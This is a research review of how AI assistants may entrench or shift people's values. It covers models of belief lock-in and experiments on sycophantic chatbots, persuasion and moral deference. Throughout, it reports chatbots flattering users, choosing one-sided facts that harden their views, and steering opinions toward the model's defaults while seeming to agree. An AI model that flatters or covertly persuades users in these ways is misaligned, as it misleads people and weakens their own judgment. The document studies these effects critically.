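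Lock-in depends on whether evidence gains or loses weight each time it goes around the loop. If each of N − 1 people reports one unit of evidence, the assistant counts (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person then counts (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units when the assistant reports back. The repeated evidence fades if this number is below 1. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. With a hundred people, this happens when λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed about 0.1.

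For the general case, Qiu and colleagues use the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which for the shared assistant is √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂). If it is below 1, everyone's aggregate belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's aggregate belief has probability 0 of converging on the truth, and with the shared assistant this holds for everyone. The theorem as printed refers to the private averages, which depend only on each agent's own observations and converge on the truth anyway, but the proof concerns the aggregate beliefs. Fifteen simulations at each of three settings fit the version about aggregate beliefs. The group found the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, tended towards it with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

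"False" can mean very slightly false here. The final belief is a weighted average of everyone's observations, with the most weight on the earliest. For a hundred people at 1.1, its error would typically be only about 2% of the error in one person's single observation. More worryingly, new evidence no longer has any influence. If the early evidence had a shared bias, or if aid improved after the group had settled, nobody would correct their aggregate belief. These people would be entrenched, unlike the users in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

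The threshold is easy to pass only if trust doesn't shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink this way, since a conversation with five friends can influence someone more than a poll of five million people. If the weights the assistant placed on all its users added up to 1, the loop would amplify beliefs only if λ₂ exceeded 1, meaning that people trusted the assistant's evidence more than their own. They also mention forces against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire from sources other than people.

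Sycophancy has a more direct role here than in the DeepMind model. For one user with a personal assistant, N is 2 and lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1. A sycophantic assistant gives great weight to its user's beliefs, so its λ₁ is high. If it counts Ruth's opinion double (λ₁ = 2), lock-in requires only that she give its reports a weight above one half.

### From simulated agents to real conversations

To test whether something similar happens when agents express beliefs in words, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, hold opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and then revised their own opinions. The authority was the same model with access to the group's opinions.

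On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale, which ran from 0 to 1. Views about Ginsburg were balanced on average at first and ended at around 0.9. But the agents had instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may explain why they ended near the extremes. They also received no new evidence from outside. The simulation shows that opinions can converge through such a loop, but it provides little information about how people would behave.

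Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the tips. Their main measure of diversity is high if two concepts picked at random tend to lie on distant branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

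The diversity of these concepts in people's messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Diversity also rose for GPT-3.5-turbo on two of the five other measures. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more things.

They found more support for the idea that new versions of a model reduce diversity. They looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when the site switched versions, because most influences on what people talk about change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data, although the other measures gave a different result for one of them. They also followed the heaviest 1% of users, adjusting for who the users were and other differences. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures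 but statistically significant on only two, not including the main measure (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity dropped at these dates. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which might change what people ask about. It is also unclear what the drops mean for values. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention the same concepts and so count as alike. And if assistants flattered all their users into keeping their present views, the variety of views might not fall at all. A loss of diversity can indicate that a shared model is drawing people together, but it is a poor way to detect millions of people each becoming entrenched separately.

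### What could serve as the right answer

Both models assume that there is something people can be right or wrong about. In Qiu and colleagues' model, this is an unknown quantity with one true value, which suits a question about aid. They also worry that, where no objective truth exists, people could converge on harmful beliefs such as support for slavery, but their theorem doesn't cover such cases. A moral realist can apply the theorem by treating the quantity as a moral fact.

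In the DeepMind model, E is the set of values that brings people the most benefit under current conditions, and these can be very different from what is right. Josiah, the abolitionist, might have found it easier in some places to approve of slavery. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish good changes in society from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong attachment to past values may protect people from the harmful kind. Adaptive alignment would weaken that protection just when society moved away from people's values.

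Some of the same researchers have doubts about a single target. Osindero also co-wrote an essay with Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, *Societal and technological progress*. *Societal and technological progress* opens with a pragmatist's remark that moral progress is more like sewing a huge quilt than like seeing some deep truth more clearly. If that is right, people can add to their morality or repair it, but there is no finished version for them to lag behind.

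Idealised values are a natural substitute, and an anti-realist can accept them. If E stands for Ruth's idealised values, a lag means that she hasn't yet reached a view she would endorse. This changes the meaning of w, because society may reward Ruth for fitting in but doesn't reliably reward her for moving towards what she would think on reflection. She has to do the reflecting herself, so w now measures how much she reflects and how well. An assistant that soothed away her doubts would lower w directly, and her lag would grow even if the assistant's picture of her was up to date. Sycophancy could then cause the lag as well as hide it.

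The substitution works less well if Ruth could reach more than one view she would endorse. An assistant that kept her near one of them wouldn't be holding her back, even if she was far from the others. Her idealised values might also shift to fit the life she has led. The equation for double stagnation then applies to a single person, with κ as the strength of this shift. Her actual values could stay close to her idealised ones because the assistant had slowed changes in both.

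Qiu and colleagues' model also has a problem if people's idealised values differ. What Ruth learned in Malawi is evidence about what she would endorse, but weaker evidence about what Omar would. Suppose each person's experience points to their own right answer and the assistant has no evidence of its own. Below the threshold, each person's belief then settles at a mixture of their own answer and the group's average, in which the average's share is exactly (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that share were 0.25, a quarter of Ruth's view of what she owes would come from the average user. The region below the threshold counts as safe under the theorem, but it is safe only if everyone is looking for the same answer.

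Some of the results don't need a target, so an anti-realist can use them without deciding which values are correct. The DeepMind equations describe how quickly people respond to a change in whatever pulls on them, whether or not it pulls them toward good values, and the equations from Qiu and colleagues describe how much weight new evidence gets. This is close to what entrenchment means. But responding more slowly isn't always worse. Suppose a propaganda campaign pulls on people for 20 steps and then stops. With w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, it would move someone with no assistant 63% of the way to the propagandists' values, but someone whose assistant had an influence of 0.4 only 23% of the way. If Ruth had spent those 20 steps in Malawi with the same assistant, she would have learned less there.

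## What experiments show about agreeable assistants and fixed views

The models of entrenchment make assumptions about how people react when an assistant agrees with them. Several teams have tested these assumptions by having people talk to chatbots about their quarrels, politics or money. In some experiments, agreement made people more confident that they were right. But in the largest experiment on choices, a moderately flattering chatbot moved people away from what they were first inclined to do.

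### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants approve of what users do. Among replies to open-ended advice questions that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the 11 models did so 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes this gap as 48 percent more than humans, but the difference is 48 percentage points. A 48 percent increase would raise the rate from 39% to only about 58%. The study's best-known figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do, is also in percentage points and appears to be an average of such differences.

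These rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear position. Explicit endorsements are much rarer as a share of all replies, at about 12% for humans and 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Two of the 11 models endorsed no more often than humans by this measure. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

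Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. One poster, for instance, had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

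The table gives the differences between people who got approval and people who got disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
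| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label of the reply significantly affected these two outcomes. In the imagined disputes, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The effects were smaller for real conflicts. Willingness to repair was about a tenth lower after an approving conversation, but on average it was still above the midpoint of the scale.

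The approving chatbot in the live experiment was realistic. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both models endorsed users' actions about as often. The other chatbot was much less like an ordinary assistant, because Cheng and colleagues instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. The experiment therefore compared approval with blame. It had no group without a chatbot conversation, and participants rated themselves only afterward, so a difference of one point could mean that approval made people feel more in the right, that blame made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

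It is also unclear whether the people with real conflicts were wrong to feel surer. The researchers chose kinds of dispute in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, so some participants were probably in the right. An assistant that blamed those participants would have made their judgment less accurate and made them more willing to apologise when they had no need to.

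A later experiment did include an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes how Hall and Hart asked 438 people to pick a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies that explained their thinking more fully. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how much people engaged with the problem.

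That last result suggests that ordinary assistants already give people something close to flattery. It fits the rule-guessing experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where a standard chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one told to confirm people's guesses. But Hall and Hart measured how hard people thought and how much they felt they had learned, which doesn't show whether they changed their views. Someone may write a long reply to a challenge without changing their mind, or change it after writing one line.

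### Politics and moral dilemmas

Political views are closer to values than judgments about a quarrel are. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments in which 3,285 Americans discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate the views of one group and question those of another, and gave it no instructions for a third. A fourth group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the other three topics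 and GPT-5.

Talking to the validating chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and talking to the questioning one had the opposite effect. The design separates the effect of flattery from that of criticism, so the results show that flattery itself can make attitudes more extreme. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from the standard models, which had no instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe the other results a little more cautiously, noting that the instructed chatbots only sometimes shifted attitudes.

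The null result matters because most people use an assistant without asking it to flatter them. Standard models could still have a small effect on political attitudes that the experiments missed. But the experiments would probably have detected a large effect, since about 500 people talked to a standard model across the two of them, if the four groups were of similar size.

Participants in the political experiments also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, a finding that bears more directly on entrenchment. Someone who takes disagreement as a sign of bias seems to have a good reason to ignore it, and might keep ignoring it after the conversation ends. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined disputes, the approving reply had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. After the live conversations, people spontaneously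 called the chatbot objective or unbiased about equally often whether it had approved of them (7%) or blamed them (8%). In the political experiments, participants also rated their own intelligence and empathy higher, relative to the average person's, after talking to sycophantic chatbots.

Ryu and colleagues studied moral choices and compared sycophantic assistants with a neutral one, a milder comparison than blame. They recruited 31 people in Korea, aged 20 to 41, who already had some experience with AI. Each person considered three dilemmas. One involved the friend who had confessed to a crime, another a friend whose fiancé had been unfaithful, and the third a sibling who needed money for a failing business when the participant's partner didn't want them to give it. Participants chose what to do, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, talked to a version of GPT-4o, then chose and rated again.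 The assistant was actively sycophantic for one dilemma, passively sycophantic for another, and neutral for the third.

Confidence rose by 9.0 points after active sycophancy, 8.4 after passive sycophancy and 4.7 after the neutral conversation. People rarely changed their choice, whichever assistant they had, doing so in only three of 93 sessions (3.2%). The choices therefore don't show whether sycophancy made people harder to persuade, because even the neutral assistant rarely changed them.

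The groups differed more on a questionnaire about open-mindedness that participants answered after each conversation. On the dogmatism items, scored from 1 to 7 with higher scores meaning more open-minded, participants averaged 5.18 with the neutral assistant, 4.09 with the actively sycophantic one and 4.29 with the passively sycophantic one. In interviews, participants said the neutral assistant's questions felt uncomfortable at first. But some described their final position as more "sophisticated" or "concrete", although it was usually the one they had started with. One participant felt after a few exchanges with a sycophantic assistant that there was "no need to talk anymore".

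This is roughly the difference between a considered conviction and a view that is becoming entrenched, and comparing people's choices before and after would have missed it. The passive assistant, which mostly did not challenge people, did about as badly as the one that praised them.

A sample of 31 people is too small to rely on heavily, and it could easily hide a real difference between the two kinds of sycophancy. The questionnaire was also about how people had thought during the conversation. An assistant that keeps bringing up the other side gives its user more chances to consider it, so some of the difference may reflect the conversations rather than any lasting change in the users.

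### Thirty decisions with a flattering chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann studied what happens when people have to act. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each one ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. They took the set from earlier economics research, so they could not have picked tasks to suit a result. Some tasks, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Others depended on what the participant cared about. In one, people had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would receive double the amount, with a 10% chance that the money would be lost.

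After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or sending a lot. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group decided straight away. The second talked for about three minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT. The third talked to the same chatbot, but it had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. In both chatbot groups, the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

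The measure of polarisation was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. The unit is the standard deviation, which reflects how much choices on a task ordinarily vary from person to person.

| What participants did before deciding | Considerations from the chatbot that favoured their leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
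| Nothing | none given | 1.03 |
| Talked to the ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Talked to the more sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with people on each side moving roughly a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other.

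Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this effect, but it didn't leave participants further apart than people who had talked to nobody. The margin of error runs from a gap 0.10 smaller to one 0.04 larger, so any average polarising effect is probably small.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the chatbot's effect somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and when nearly everyone who leans towards an option then chooses it, any added randomness in their choices will bring the two groups closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also ran the analysis using people's certainty about which option was better, instead of their choice, on those three tasks. The effect shrank to 0.13 but was still clearly in the same direction.

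Eight of the tasks raised moral or social questions. They included sending money to a stranger, which is a small-scale version of Ruth's problem, redistributing a prize from a winner to a loser, contributing to a common pot and putting a value on a cure for a disease. The effect on these tasks did not differ significantly from the effect on the others. The estimated effect was a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The chatbot seemed to widen the gap in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and the evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.054).

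Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and few expected this result. Of these researchers, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. Asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would push choices apart, and senior researchers did no better than junior ones. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy by itself would push them apart.

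Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not thought of. Someone who leans towards keeping the $3 has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping it, so one reason for sending it may influence them more than several reasons they already knew. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

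Part of the effect may have come from clarifying the rules. The effect was 0.36 among people who had initially got a question about the rules wrong and 0.19 among everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance. After five years, Ruth is unlikely to be confused about the rules.

Another possibility is that three minutes of thinking would have had the same effect without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this because the effect depended on what the chatbot said, and was no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide. These are reasonable points, but the experiment had no group that spent the three minutes writing down its own reasons, which would have tested the idea more directly.

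After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people also became more certain of the exact choice they had just made, such as sending $1.20. But compared with people who had not talked to a chatbot, they were no surer, and if anything slightly less sure, that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards. So they seem to have grown more confident in where they ended up, which was often some way from where they started, rather than more fixed in their first view.

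The experiment's ordinary chatbot was more one-sided than most of the other models tested. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. All of them gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. One-sidedness showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. Even if the slight upward drift in the data were real, models would take ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version. The comparison dates from May 2026 and used only the first reply to each message, so it would miss models that start out balanced and give way later in a conversation.

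### Compared with what?

Conlon and Schwardmann found that neither of their chatbots polarised people compared with deciding without one. But the more sycophantic chatbot left the two groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, so without the no-chatbot group they might well have concluded that sycophancy polarises people. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no such group, and their second chatbot was much harsher than Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary one. Their result and the 0.22 figure can both be true because they are answers to different questions.

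The right comparison depends on what the assistant replaces. If Omar would otherwise have told a friend about the beef stock and been told to apologise, the loss from using an agreeable assistant is close to what Cheng and colleagues measured. If he would have brooded alone, the comparison with no conversation is the better guide, and the assistant might have helped him by mentioning something he had missed. Ruth had a friend who disagreed with her, but they fell out over the subject, and after that she may have had nobody else to discuss it with.

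The comparison group doesn't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues also had a group that never discussed the topic, and their standard models did not bring political attitudes closer together. One likely reason is that people have heard the arguments about abortion and gun control many times, so a chatbot that mentions a few of them adds little. But few people have thought about how much of $3 to send through an unreliable channel, so almost anything a chatbot says about it could be new to them. If this is right, the helpful effect should be weakest for the views that people have held longest and discussed most, which include many of their values.

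Quarrels also differ from the 30 tasks in how much information the assistant has. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had nearly all the relevant information, because the opening message described the decision. In a quarrel, an assistant has only what one party has chosen to tell it. It can remind Omar that his sister has feelings, but it cannot tell him that she cried about the soup, which he may not know himself. Even a fair assistant therefore has less to offer against his account.

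People also have more at stake in a quarrel than in choosing how much to pay for coffee, because admitting that they wronged a sister means thinking a little worse of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved, and they cite the work on politics and interpersonal conflict as suggestive evidence. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so it isn't known which matters most.

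The studies agree more about what causes sycophancy's effects when it has any. In the political experiments, the cause was the one-sided choice of facts. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone made no difference to how right people felt, and that the approving chatbot rarely raised the other person's point of view. So removing compliments from an assistant without changing which arguments it selects would probably not fix much.

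Finally, the experiments measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked what people intended to do about a real conflict but did not check whether anyone apologised. Rathje and colleagues asked about attitudes. Only Conlon and Schwardmann observed choices with consequences, and usually only a few dollars were at stake. People take much larger decisions to their assistants. Lee cites a Korean survey in which 17.8% of the 449 people who had used AI for counselling or their mental health said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how many of them were already leaning towards that decision.

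### Do people want more flattery?

Companies have a reason to supply flattery if users reward it, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that users do. In their experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones.

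Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, although that difference may be due to chance. All of these effects are tiny. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 for a later task than the older GPT-4o, so the quality of the model seems to have mattered a good deal more to them.

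The two results don't really conflict. Cheng and colleagues gave some people approval and others blame, and unsurprisingly, approval got better ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with a more flattering one. Both results make sense if people like some flattery but not an unlimited amount, and if today's assistants are already near the level they like best. Hall and Hart's finding that people enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one also fits this explanation.

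This should reassure anyone who expects competition to make assistants ever more sycophantic. It is less reassuring about how sycophantic they already are, because a company whose product is near the peak has no commercial reason to change it. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their results don't show whether users would accept one. The closest thing to a test is Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot, which people liked less even though they felt they had learned more from it.

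What people want may also depend on how settled their views are. Some of Ryu and colleagues' participants said they preferred validation when they had made up their minds and challenge when they were unsure. If that is common, people will seek the least challenge to the views they are surest of, even though those are the views on which an honest critic has the most to add compared with an agreeable assistant.

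Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people turn to AI especially for the decisions where it pushes them furthest, and found no sign of this. Participants were somewhat less keen to consult a chatbot about the moral tasks than about the others. Those who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. Regular users may have learned to ignore the praise and listen for the objections, but they may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to practice. Participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot in the same way as everyone else.

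### One conversation or five years

None of these studies followed anyone's values over months. The conversations lasted a few minutes, and the researchers took their final measurements in the same sitting. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* followed up after two weeks, but it tested a chatbot meant to change people's minds rather than agree with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the effect they found is likely to be stable over time, mainly because newer models are not much more sycophantic than older ones. That comparison doesn't show what happens to one person who uses the same model for years. They also found that the effect did not fade over the ten tasks, but each task raised a new subject, whereas Ruth took the same subject to her assistant every Sunday.

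Multiplying the short-run effect doesn't give a reliable estimate of the long-run one either. Five conversations that each closed the gap by 0.22 would eliminate it, yet nobody expects a quarter of an hour with a chatbot to bring the least and most generous people into agreement. Adding up the effects on conviction in the quarrel experiments would be just as unreliable. People might get used to an assistant's approval and discount it. Or they might come to trust it, tell it more and consult their friends less, so that each conversation influences them more than the last. The published experiments are too short to establish which is more likely.

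A study could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to an ordinary assistant, a franker one or none for most of a year, then testing for entrenchment by presenting them with whatever they had said in advance would count against their views. The existing experiments don't include this last test, even within a single session. They measure people's views and confidence at the end, but don't then present a strong objection to see whether the flattered participants have become less receptive to it. Omar might feel a full point more in the right after talking to his assistant and still apologise as soon as his sister told him what the soup had meant to her.

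## Whether the same assistant can both flatter and persuade

Value drift and entrenchment are compatible predictions, because the same assistant could cause both. It could harden Omar's view of his quarrel with his sister and, in the same week, talk him out of his views on immigration. It could also change a value and then entrench it. Ruth's assistant might persuade her in the first year to give away half her income, then reinforce that commitment by agreeing with her for the next four.

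### Who sets the direction

A sycophantic assistant pushes users further towards the views they already hold. It makes Helen more confident that eating meat is wrong and Omar more confident that it isn't. If assistants had no other influence, people would grow surer of their views and society would stay about as divided as before.

The direction can also come from the model's defaults, the leanings it picked up in training, whether or not anyone intended them. These defaults push Helen and Omar the same way. A third party can also set the direction, as when a political campaign instructs a chatbot to argue for its candidate. The main risk is entrenchment when the direction comes from the user, and drift in the other two cases.

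Some cases are mixed. If Omar asks who was in the wrong about the soup, the answer may depend partly on the model's default opinions about family quarrels and partly on the one-sided story he told it. Still, sorting cases this way explains why studies of persuasion and studies of flattery can report opposite effects without contradicting each other. In most persuasion experiments, the researchers choose which way the chatbot argues.

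### What happens when a chatbot is told to persuade

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites two experiments in which AI changed people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

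Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still kept 36% to 42% of the original shift.

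Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, adding less than one point even when the model had the participant's starting opinion and reasons.

The experiments on sycophancy found something similar, as a one-sided choice of facts increased people's certainty more than praise did. An assistant that flatters Omar and one that persuades him may therefore both work mostly by choosing which facts he hears, though they differ in whose conclusion those facts support.

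More recent work removes some of the doubts about how strong these effects are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people do as well as what they think.

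*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closer to Ruth's case because it covers values outside politics. Its 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated from 1 to 9 how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, so it nearly always argued against the participant's first judgment, which is the reverse of sycophancy.

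The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 people were in that comparison. Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as a neutral one and found it no more convincing, which suggests they didn't notice it was trying to persuade them.

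The ratings might have drifted towards the middle anyway, since extreme answers often do when people are asked again. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because they were about acts whose ratings started near the middle, at about 5.4. The researchers report that separate analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample is small, and a larger experiment with a better-matched comparison would be more convincing.

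### Deferring to moral advice

People may change their minds because a reason convinces them or because the assistant told them to, and the difference matters for reflection. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds a stranger online who would pay $300.

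In the first study, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI but followed advice attributed to either equally.

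In the second study, 490 people could form an opinion of a chatbot before it advised them on a dilemma. It first answered some people's questions sensibly and gave others nonsense, such as telling one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily sessions of interpretive dance. Participants who got sensible answers rated the quality of its advice 71 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who got nonsense. Both versions then gave the same advice about the dilemma, and the researchers found no sign that the earlier nonsense made the chatbot less persuasive.

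In the third study, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons seem to have moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

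The third study doesn't quite support that conclusion. The text without reasons mentioned the $300 offer again, and no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought about the money again. But if the conclusion is roughly right, drift and entrenchment are less opposed than they seem, because people who adopt a view on an assistant's recommendation or keep one because of its approval haven't weighed the reasons.

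### Agreeing in manner while arguing in substance

None of these experiments shows what an assistant does when nobody has told it to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked about it aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, a model since retired. The rest, who are the comparison group in the table, recorded a short statement of their own views.

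| What the model was told to maintain | Shift in opinion, compared with no AI conversation | Conversations judged sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 98.2% |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 87.4% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 86.9% |

The top row is the most important because the model had no position to defend and was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, yet opinions moved in one direction. The people who disagreed with that direction moved most. If the assistant had only reflected people's views back to them, those who thought feminism had gone too far would have moved the other way, if at all.

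The transcripts suggest how an assistant can both flatter and persuade. The model praised the user's insight in nearly all the conversations, and it also reframed the user's point in nearly all of them. If a user complained that feminism ignores men, for example, the model could flatter them by calling the remark perceptive, then argue for the other side by saying that rigid ideas about gender harm men too.

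Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and how far people's opinions moved. Very few conversations lacked sycophancy, which weakens this evidence. The margin of error is about half a point either way, which is larger than the whole shift in the top row. An AI judge also had to decide when softened disagreement left the user's position effectively unchallenged, and it labeled 98% of conversations sycophantic, so the label may not distinguish much between them. Sycophancy was, however, associated with users feeling that the model shared their views, enjoying the conversation and finding the model persuasive.

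The shift may not be value drift. The researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far", and a person who changed her mind because of a statistic she hadn't known might be glad to have heard it. But she would probably be about as glad if the model had given her only statistics that supported its default position.

### Verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* shows what people ask of an assistant when no researcher has chosen the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a value judgment distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. A transcript rarely reveals those values, so they measured the potential for distortion instead, based on whether the user was handing moral judgments over to the AI.

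In mild cases, the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion about values but kept the final say, while in severe ones the user systematically relied on the assistant to decide what was right. Anthropic puts the rates at roughly 1 conversation in 70 for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate ones and 1 in 2,100 for severe ones, or about 2% of conversations in total. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have almost 50,000 severe cases daily.

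These are rates of risk, and the week's sample contained no detected case of actual distortion. This offers limited reassurance because the method relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation. Someone whose values had drifted and who liked the result would show no such signs, and neither would Priya, who felt better each time the assistant soothed her doubts about being a vegetarian.

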